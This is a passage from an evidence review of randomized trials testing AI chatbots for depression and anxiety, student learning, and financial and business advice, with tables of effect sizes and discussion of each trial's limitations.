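*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* compared a Spanish-language chatbot with books. Over three months, anxiety scores fell by 2.00 points among 15 mothers who used the chatbot and by 1.46 points among 13 mothers who received books. A difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65).

### Depression scores across the trials

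All five main trials used the PHQ-9, so their results can be put on one scale. Negative numbers in the table favor the chatbot named in the first column. The intervals for Therabot and Limbic Care are approximations calculated from the published standard deviations. The Therabot calculation assumes that the 142 participants with depression were split evenly between the groups.

| Chatbot | Comparison | Length | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
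|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | −3.5 | −5.5 to −1.5 |
| ChatMind | No chatbot | 3 weeks | −2.7 | −4.7 to −0.6 |
| ChatGPT | No chatbot | 3 weeks | −2.5 | −4.6 to −0.3 |
| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | −2.0 | −2.6 to −1.4 |
| Maternal health chatbot | Children's books | 12 months | −0.2 | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | −0.2 | −2.6 to 2.2 |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.8 |

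Chatbots reduced depression by two to three and a half points compared with waiting or no treatment, but by almost nothing compared with another chatbot or a workbook. The trials also differed in how depressed people were and how much they used the chatbot, which could explain part of this gap. Those differences matter much less in Kuta and colleagues' trial, which compared the same ChatMind users with both an untreated group and a group given ChatGPT. The ChatMind users' advantage was 2.7 points over the untreated group and 0.2 points over the ChatGPT group.

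Older chatbots sometimes keep their advantage over reading material. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, describes a trial in which Woebot reduced depression more than a self-help e-book did after two weeks, with an effect size of 0.44. In a trial of another chatbot against a waiting list, the effect size was 0.98. The Limbic result may therefore depend on how closely the workbook matched the app.

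### What the pooled estimates combine

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants in a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. They found an effect size of 0.40 for depression in favor of chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62) and 0.03 for anxiety (−0.09 to 0.15).

These averages combine trials with different comparison groups. Five of the ten trials compared a chatbot with a book or e-book, three with a waiting list and two with usual care. The waiting-list trials were larger and supplied 814 of the 1,301 participants. The pooled figure for depression therefore falls somewhere between the benefit over waiting and the benefit over reading.

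Eight of the ten chatbots were also of an older, retrieval-based kind that chose from an existing set of responses, and only two generated their own. Yuan and colleagues repeated their search in August 2026 but added no trials, so their estimates leave out Therabot, Limbic Care and Kai. The near-zero result for anxiety is reasonably precise for the chatbots they covered, but it provides little evidence about current LLMs.

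Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, analyzed rule-based chatbots separately from those built on large language models. They pooled 15 studies, some of them not fully randomized. The comparison groups got nothing, a book or human care. Positive numbers mean the chatbot groups did better.

| Kind of chatbot | Effect on depression (95% confidence interval) | Effect on anxiety (95% confidence interval) |
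|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| LLM-based | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The best estimates are higher for LLMs than for the older chatbots, but the intervals for LLMs range from serious harm to an implausibly large benefit. When the search was done in July 2025, there was too little evidence to tell whether LLMs were better than the older chatbots, or even whether they helped. The first author works for a Beijing technology company.

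A meta-analysis would be more useful if it separated trials by comparison group as well as by type of chatbot. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier reviews for mixing these categories and set out to separate them.

### Loneliness and dependence

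A chatbot could improve people's depression and anxiety scores while harming them in other ways, for instance by replacing their friends. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, looked for such effects in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut back.

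The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Those assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people assigned to personal topics came to rely on the AI more than people who debated policy. Both results can be right, because people free to choose their topics may also choose personal ones.

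Voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots, but this advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The finding about heavy users is only partly randomized, because the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy users of a voice chatbot may therefore differ from heavy users of a text one.

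The most widely repeated finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. The amount of use was not randomized, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have had more time and reason to talk to a chatbot. The year-long trial with mothers has the same ambiguity. Those who used the chatbot most had higher anxiety scores, but anxious mothers may have had more questions to ask.

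Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it daily for a month makes people lonelier than not using it. To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would need to randomize how much people use a chatbot, for example by limiting some people's daily use.

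## Do students learn more with AI help?

Some of the most impressive results in education come from students who can still use the AI while they are being tested, whereas trials of therapy chatbots measure how people feel after using the chatbot. The students' marks may rise because the AI taught them something or because it did the work for them, and only a later test without the AI can show which.

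Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe an early trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program in Python over ten sessions. A randomly chosen group had an AI that could write code. That group did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but on a test without the AI straight afterward, it scored 61.3% and the other group scored 62.9%.

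### The Turkish mathematics trial

The best-known trial to measure both took place at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, assigned nearly a thousand students to use one of two chatbots built on GPT-4 or no AI.

GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave a full solution when asked. GPT Tutor used the same model, but the researchers told it to give hints in small steps and never the whole solution. They also gave it the correct answer to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

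The researchers assigned about 50 classes to the three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced on their own and then took a closed-book exam. Each exam question closely matched one of the practice problems. Students without AI practiced with their notes and textbook.

The main analysis covers 839 students. Scores in the table are out of 100. Each AI group's score is the average score without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI.

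| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 points, or 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points. In the simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had preregistered, the loss was 3.5 points.

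GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did about as well on the exam as students who practiced with a textbook and no AI. The safeguards seem to have prevented the harm. A sizable benefit is unlikely, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher.

Many students in the GPT Base group probably copied its answers. Their most common opening messages repeated the question or asked for the answer. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' practice scores. If its explanations had confused them, they might also have done worse on the matching exam questions, but they did not.

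GPT Tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, and the trial did not test those two changes separately. Withholding answers is the more likely reason it was safer, since GPT Base's mistakes seem to explain little of the exam loss. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in high-school math, but students who copy from them could still miss out on practice.

Students with GPT Base didn't notice the harm. They rated their learning and exam performance as highly as students without AI rated theirs. Students with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher, although they did no better. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help than students who had never had it.

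The exam came right after the practice, so it did not measure how much students remembered weeks later. Practice scores also counted toward final grades, which gave students a reason to copy. They might have copied less if the practice had been ungraded.

### Tutors designed for teaching

An AI tutor at Harvard University produced much larger gains. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 194 students in a physics course. One group studied a topic at home with a GPT-4 tutor while the other covered the same material in a class built around problem-solving. The groups swapped methods the following week.

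The tutor took students through each problem one part at a time, using step-by-step solutions that the instructors had written. According to the broadcaster KQED, it also had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

On a test after the lesson, the median score was 4.5 with the AI tutor and 3.5 in the class, up from 2.75 before the lessons. The preprint therefore says that students learned more than twice as much with the AI. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), says only that they learned "significantly more". The preprint gives an effect size of 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.73 to 1.3 after allowing for students who scored too close to the maximum to show their full gain.

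Extra teaching time can't explain the result, because students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor and about 60 minutes learning in class. But the AI lesson also included videos and let students work at their own pace, so a well-made online lesson without a chatbot might have produced some of the gain.

Missing scores are another concern. If all 194 students had completed both lessons and tests, each method would have 194 scores, but the analysis has 174 for the class and only 142 for the AI tutor. If students who struggled with the AI lesson were less likely to finish it, the comparison would be biased toward the AI tutor.

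Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British math platform, compared an AI tutor with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Over seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When they got a unit's first question wrong, 91 of them received prewritten hints and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

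The supervising tutors could edit or replace any message LearnLM drafted. They approved 76.4% with no more than two characters changed, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

| Share of students answering correctly | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

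Students' performance on the next topic is the better test of learning, because they had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on that question was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The trial gives stronger evidence that supervised LearnLM was better than hints, though students who chatted with a tutor also got more attention.

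A qualified teacher took part in every chat, so the trial tested whether AI drafts helped a human tutor, and its results may not apply to LearnLM alone. When tutors edited LearnLM's messages, they did so most often to adjust the pace, often because repeated questions might frustrate a student who wanted to move on. Students also switched between the two kinds of tutoring from one chat to the next, so the trial can't show the effect of spending weeks with only one kind.

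Tutors can also use AI without students seeing it. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggests replies to online tutors when a student makes a mistake. The trial randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without the tool for seven weeks. They taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, all previously below grade level in math, in a southern US school district.

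Students were 4 percentage points more likely to pass a short test at the end of the lesson if their tutor had the tool. The gain was up to 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. Students got no extra lessons, but tutors with the tool were trained to use it. Wang and colleagues think the training had little effect because all the tutors had already learned similar teaching methods. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

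The researchers originally planned to use a standardized year-end math test as their main measure. They changed this because students could have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in the next, which made the comparison less clear. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise year-end scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is a very small gain, though the tool is also very cheap.

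### Extra lessons or better lessons?

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a World Bank program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. According to allAfrica, 800 students attended after-school classes in computer rooms twice a week, and a teacher introduced the topic at the start of each class.

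De Simone and colleagues report a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in students' overall score. Contractor and Reyes point out that this score included knowledge of AI and digital skills, which the program taught directly. The gain was 0.24 in English and 0.21 on the school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam result is especially useful because the school set the exam, rather than the people running the program.

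In the Blavatnik School of Government's *People-centred AI in education*, a World Bank specialist equates the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. By that conversion, a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so even a modest effect looks like a lot of schooling.

The result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from Copilot, because the program added about a dozen English classes and a teacher's time. Six weeks of after-school reading groups without a chatbot might also have helped. Isolating the chatbot's effect would require a comparison group that took the same classes without it.

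A trial in Sierra Leone used AI during ordinary lessons. Contractor and Reyes report that the LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 math classes either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Among the 1,423 students analyzed, those in the AI classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test without AI. Because the AI replaced part of the usual teaching, extra lessons are a less likely explanation for the higher scores than in Nigeria, but new equipment and closer attention from staff may have contributed.

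In England, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutor, with students' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which most students take at 16. Medly raised test scores by 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). But 27.7% of the Medly group and 33.2% of the other group never took the final test. Losing so many students weakens the comparison, and Medly may also have led students to revise for longer.

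Two studies compared AI with human help more directly. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested written math hints with 274 people. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% with no help, and gains from ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints did not differ significantly. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is wide for education, where many useful programs have smaller effects.

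### Do the gains last?

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use ordinary ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70% of that group did so. Everyone then took a test without AI, and a week later they returned for another test and essay that they had not known about.

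On the immediate test, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. Cheating may explain some of that gap, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the test's rules. Leaving out students who admitted doing so lowers the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations. No one broke the rules that time, but the result is less certain (p = 0.068).

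Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, but ChatGPT had written some of that text. The second essays are better evidence of learning because students wrote them without AI. On those, the AI group's advantage was 0.24 standard deviations (p = 0.083).

Students in the Middlebury and Turkish trials may have fared differently because they used AI in different ways. The Middlebury undergraduates most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while many of the Turkish students, who had a set of problems to solve, just wanted the answers. The undergraduates also had strong academic records and may have been better at studying on their own.

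Students in the AI group also judged AI's effect more accurately, at least after using it. They guessed that it had raised their later test scores by 3.0 points, close to the estimated effect of 3.9. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials in which some students had AI help and others did not, and all then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Individual estimates ranged from the 0.19 loss with GPT Base to a gain of 0.86 in a trial with 95 undergraduates, so the average is of little use for predicting how a particular chatbot would affect a particular class.

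More recent university trials have also found that better coursework does not always lead to better exam results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a mathematical proof course, where 75 randomly chosen students got an AI chatbot and homework feedback earlier than 78 others. The early group did better on homework but averaged 70.0 on a midterm without AI, compared with 71.5 for the others. However, 16 of the 75 never tried the AI before the other group got access.

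In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a small crossover trial, students prepared for group discussions with or without a custom chatbot. When students used the chatbot, faculty rated their preparation 0.71 standard deviations higher and their discussion 0.78 higher. On a delayed test, students averaged 1.7 out of 2 with the chatbot and 1.5 without it (p = 0.052). A two-point test is too short to show clearly how much of the advantage remained.

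Programmers show a similar pattern. In a trial at the Technical University of Munich, 275 students did a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or with no AI (Contractor and Reyes). Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither had learned more when tested later. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test without AI than developers who had learned the library on their own.

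Working with AI can build skills in some jobs. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work that junior lawyers did. This may be because senior lawyers know enough to learn from a good draft, while junior lawyers just accept it.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's math and reading performance at first. When they later worked without AI, they gave up more easily and did worse.

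Better models may not change these results much. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between how much students learned with ChatGPT-3.5 and with the more capable ChatGPT-4. But both models are now old, and the finding doesn't rule out a modest difference between them.

### Which ways of using AI help students learn?

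Students who ask AI for explanations seem to learn more than those who ask it for finished work. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT write their first essays scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without ChatGPT, they scored slightly lower than the group without AI. Students who used ChatGPT only for explanations scored higher than that group both times.

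That comparison is weak evidence, because students chose how to use the AI. Those who handed over the writing may have cared less about the topic from the start. They also made up only 9% of the AI users, or six or seven people. Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers, but that comparison has the same self-selection problem.

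Better evidence comes from trials that gave everyone AI and randomly varied how they used it. Contractor and Reyes identify six such trials. The table includes these and a seventh from Berlin, and shows how much each change in AI use raised or lowered scores on a later test without AI. The three negative figures come from subtracting one published estimate from another, so they are especially uncertain.

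| Change to how students used the AI | Trial | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Structured sequence of prompts | Construction engineering | 0.78 |
| Written guidance | Gallegos (2026) | 0.22 |
| Hints in place of answers, plus teachers' solutions | Turkish mathematics | 0.18 |
| Required note-taking | Reading in secondary schools | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Guided tutor in place of ChatGPT | Java programming in Munich | −0.06 |
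| Written guidance | Esperanto in Nottingham | −0.16 |
| No AI for the first ten minutes | Economics in Berlin | −0.21 |

All four gains came from changes that left more of the thinking to students or told them how to use the AI to learn. The largest gain came from the engineering trial, which had only 95 students across three groups, so the true effect may be much smaller.

The other three trials show that such changes don't always work. In Nottingham, written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made students less likely to paste in questions but did not raise their exam scores. In Munich, the guided tutor was no better than ordinary ChatGPT, although students had only 90 minutes with either.

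The Berlin trial tested the idea that students should struggle with a subject before they get help. All 334 students studied two textbook excerpts, some with an AI tutor throughout, some with the tutor only after ten minutes of reading alone, and some with no tutor. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the exam than those who never had it. Those who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance. Students may understand a difficult text better if they can get explanations from the start than if they first read alone for ten minutes.

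## Does AI advice improve financial and business decisions?

It may take 40 years to find out whether advice on saving for retirement was good, so most research on AI and money stops before the financial results are known. Some studies assess only the advice itself, and others test whether people make better choices in an experiment. A trial in Kenya, however, measured how much business owners later earned.

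### Scoring the advice against a model of a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write three messages to an LLM, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. According to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, a typical message might be a question about where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterward.

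The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 imaginary people from age 22. At 26, one of them earned $68,810 and had $24,380 in savings. The simulation picked a message from a real person of similar age, income and employment, who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and replaced the figures in it with the imaginary person's. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investments of 15% to 25% of pay and a separate account for fun. A smaller model converted this advice into amounts: $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for bonds. The simulation then drew that year's investment returns and any change in pay or employment, using odds estimated from US data, and requested advice again for the same person at 27.

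Choukhmane and colleagues compared these lives with what the real people said they did with their money, and with the best choices according to an economic model. The model assumes that people want the most satisfaction from their spending over a lifetime, and that an extra dollar matters more in a lean year than in a good one. Under these assumptions, people should save while they earn well and use their savings when their income drops.

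The advice did well on broad principles. A third of the real people owned no stocks, and stocks made up about 30% of the average person's savings. Following the advice every year would lead nearly everyone to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds. It would also raise the average share of savings in stocks to around 65%, though that share would fall after about age 45. More than 20% of the real people in every age group had less than $10,000, whereas almost all the imaginary people who followed the advice had more than that by age 30.

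That comparison favors the AI, because the imaginary people followed GPT-5.2's advice exactly for decades. When the researchers applied the advice just once to each real person's finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share of savings in stocks rose by about 5 points.

GPT-5.2 did worse when people's circumstances changed.

| Situation | GPT-5.2's advice | Economic model |
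|---|---|---|
| Job loss cuts income by about half | Cut spending by about half | Barely cut spending and use savings |
| Market movements change the share of savings in stocks | Mostly leave the new share alone | Buy or sell to return to the target share |
| Retirement | Withdraw 4% of savings or less a year (over 98% of cases) | Almost always withdraw more than 4% |

The advice on job loss is the most puzzling, because GPT-5.2 told people to save for emergencies but then to spend little of those savings when they lost their jobs. It also recommended so much saving overall that the economic model could match its advice only by assuming that people value spending next year about 3% more than spending now. Economists usually assume that people value spending now more. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high targets might make sense if people tend to save less than they are told to.

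The model is a debatable standard, since the people in it know the odds of every risk they face. Someone who has just lost a job may have good reason to be more cautious.

The study estimates what would happen to people who followed the advice. It did not track anyone's real finances, and it cannot show how many people would follow the advice. It compared the advice with what people were already doing. It did not test advice from friends or search engines, although Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, told Stanford that AI advice was better than talking to friends and family or doing simple internet searches (Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*).

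### How much the wording matters

The researchers also wrote their own prompt, which gave all the relevant figures, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss and relied less on round numbers, but it still failed to rebalance people's investments.

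When the researchers added only the missing figures and a request for exact amounts to ordinary people's messages, the advice on job loss hardly changed, so missing figures were probably not the main problem with those messages. The instructions in the researchers' prompt may have mattered more, although the study did not test each part separately.

To see whether advice differs between groups of users, Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with messages from one group at a time. Women's messages led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into stocks. The gap was also 4.1% between people who got at least one question wrong on a five-question test of financial knowledge and people who got them all right. Messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth, mainly because GPT-5.2 told them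 to save less. Advice that leads to less wealth isn't necessarily worse. GPT-5.2 told people to save too much by the economic model's standard, so advice to save less could be an improvement.

To test how gender affected the model's advice, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman." Whichever label was added, the model recommended a share in diversified stocks that was 0.96 percentage points lower in a single year for messages written by women than for those written by men. Labeling the same message "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the share by another 0.54 points.

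Chance affected any single answer more than gender did. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Over many years, this random variation would partly cancel out, while a consistent difference between men and women would add up.

GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice and made similar mistakes.

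### Do people choose better investments with AI?

In a South Korean experiment, people moved toward an AI's recommendation but rarely adopted all of it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employees divided an imaginary pension among 11 products. They then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation, so both risk and return mattered.

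The researchers randomly assigned people to see one of two portfolios, which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had produced from the same table of products. GPT-4 Turbo put 30% of the money into one very risky product, while GPT-4o put in 5%. To measure the advice's influence, they scored every portfolio on a scale where GPT-4o's cautious portfolio was 0 and GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive one was 1. People who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up 0.37 higher on this scale than people who saw the cautious one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). About 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and those who did typically moved about halfway toward the one they were shown. A short explanation of the advice made no clear difference.

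The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, the extra return a portfolio offers for its risk. Everyone got AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen better or worse without it. Asked afterward, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only about 3%.

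In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points.

Unlike Luettgau and colleagues, Greubel and colleagues varied the quality of the advice, and many people followed the chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund. The two figures don't show that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice, because good advice had fewer choices to correct if most people would have chosen correctly on their own.

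The chatbot influenced people just as much when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers paid to persuade also swayed people, but less. Disclosing a conflict of interest may therefore do little to protect customers if companies use chatbots to sell their own products. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, 7% of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned Vanguard investment products, though hardly anyone had asked about specific products. De Silva considered such recommendations reasonable but told Blumberg that AI companies may have an incentive to steer people toward certain products.

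Even a chatbot with nothing to sell may not improve people's choices. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, ran a pilot, described in its *Money talks*, that compared a chatbot giving LLM-generated answers about savings accounts with an ordinary question-and-answer page. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA research finds there are important opportunities with AI* (2025) reported that people who engaged with the chatbot were less likely to choose the right product, possibly because of how it presented the information. People who found the choice difficult may also have been more likely to use the chatbot, which would make it look worse than it was. Yet trying the chatbot made people more interested in using AI for financial decisions in future.

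People may also like AI advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or no one. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The decision was a matter of values, so the experiment shows little about advice on questions with better and worse answers.

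Decisions about possible scams have clearer right answers. *Pocket Expert or Placebo?* (DuBois and Guzman, 2026) describes a registered trial of about 100 people, planned for the first week of September 2026. Participants choose among five listings for a used laptop, monitor or games console, some with warning signs such as an implausible discount or a request to pay by an unsecured method. Half can consult any LLM they like, and the other half can't use any outside help. The researchers planned to compare both groups' choices with those of ten hired scam experts. Because the control group can't search the web, the trial won't show whether an LLM helps more than a quick web search.

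Research on automated financial advice predates LLMs. In a randomized online experiment with nearly 3,500 people, a simple automated tool improved decisions about repaying debts, according to Bahr's *FCA: Debt management a 'promising domain' for robo-advice*. Choi and colleagues cite a nonrandomized study by Rossi and Utkus in which an automated service improved investors' diversification and their returns for the risk they took.

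A human adviser can make people more willing to use automated advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a German savings bank money to invest in personal loans. Some received advice from a machine-learning model (not an LLM), and others from bankers who had seen the model's recommendations and had the final say. The bankers' advice was no better on average than the model's, but customers followed it more closely, especially for risky loans, and ended up better off. They followed the bankers' advice about as closely whether or not they knew the bankers had used AI. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable trusting a human.

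### A business adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial that tested whether AI advice raised the earnings of small businesses in Kenya. The researchers recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

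The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. They instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical steps and to avoid costly or high-tech solutions. The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Both groups received regular reminders to use these resources. Only one owner later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business, so the trial in effect compared the AI with very little help.

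Over about two months, the owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in four surveys, which 97% of them completed. The researchers combined the figures into one index of business performance.

On average, the AI made no clear difference. Monthly profit averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings with the AI and 25,699 without it, according to the appendix to Otis and colleagues. The estimated effect on the index was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. For monthly profit, 0.16 standard deviations would be a gain of roughly 17%, so a worthwhile average benefit is still possible.

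The researchers had also planned to compare businesses that were above the median before the trial with those that were below it. The table gives the effects from the 2024 paper and the percentage changes from the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

| Businesses | Effect in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Change in performance |
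|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | Nearly 10% worse |
| Stronger half | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | Over 15% better |

The evidence of harm to weaker businesses is firmer than the evidence of benefit to stronger ones, whose earnings varied more. The difference between the two effects is just over 0.20 standard deviations in the published version, compared with 0.27 in the 2024 paper. It remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several effects (p = 0.02). The AI therefore seems to have widened the gap between weaker and stronger businesses, even though it had little effect on average.

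### Why did weaker businesses do worse?

Neither ignoring the AI nor asking it poor questions explains why weaker businesses did worse. Their owners sent an average of 18.7 messages each, compared with 15.5 from owners of stronger businesses, and asked about similar topics. A computer model trained to tell from the questions whether a business was in the weaker or stronger half was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI's answers to the two groups were also similar.

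The owners differed more in what they did next. Owners of stronger businesses who had the AI often described specific changes. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. Owners of weaker businesses more often turned to discounts and advertising. Without the AI, 41% of them mentioned either one when describing recent changes, and having the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points.

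Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at choosing and carrying out suggestions that suited their business. Price cuts and advertising lose money if they don't bring in enough extra sales.

Data in the appendix complicate this explanation. Among stronger businesses without the AI, 55% of owners mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the figure of about 53% for weaker businesses with it. These measures therefore can't always be harmful. Weaker businesses may have used them at the wrong time or cut prices too far, but the trial did not measure this. The explanation is plausible but much less certain than the finding that the AI affected the two groups differently, because the researchers looked for explanations after seeing the results and did not randomize which suggestions owners followed.

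The trial was also short. A price cut might reduce profit for two months and still win customers who come back later.

Many earlier workplace experiments found that AI helped the least skilled people most, as Tutor CoPilot did with the lowest-rated tutors. Otis and colleagues point out that those experiments mostly involved narrow tasks, such as answering customers' messages, in which nearly all of the AI's suggestions were useful or nearly all were harmful. The Kenyan owners each received about 24 suggestions, on subjects ranging from loyalty programs to crop rotation, and had to judge for themselves which were worth trying.

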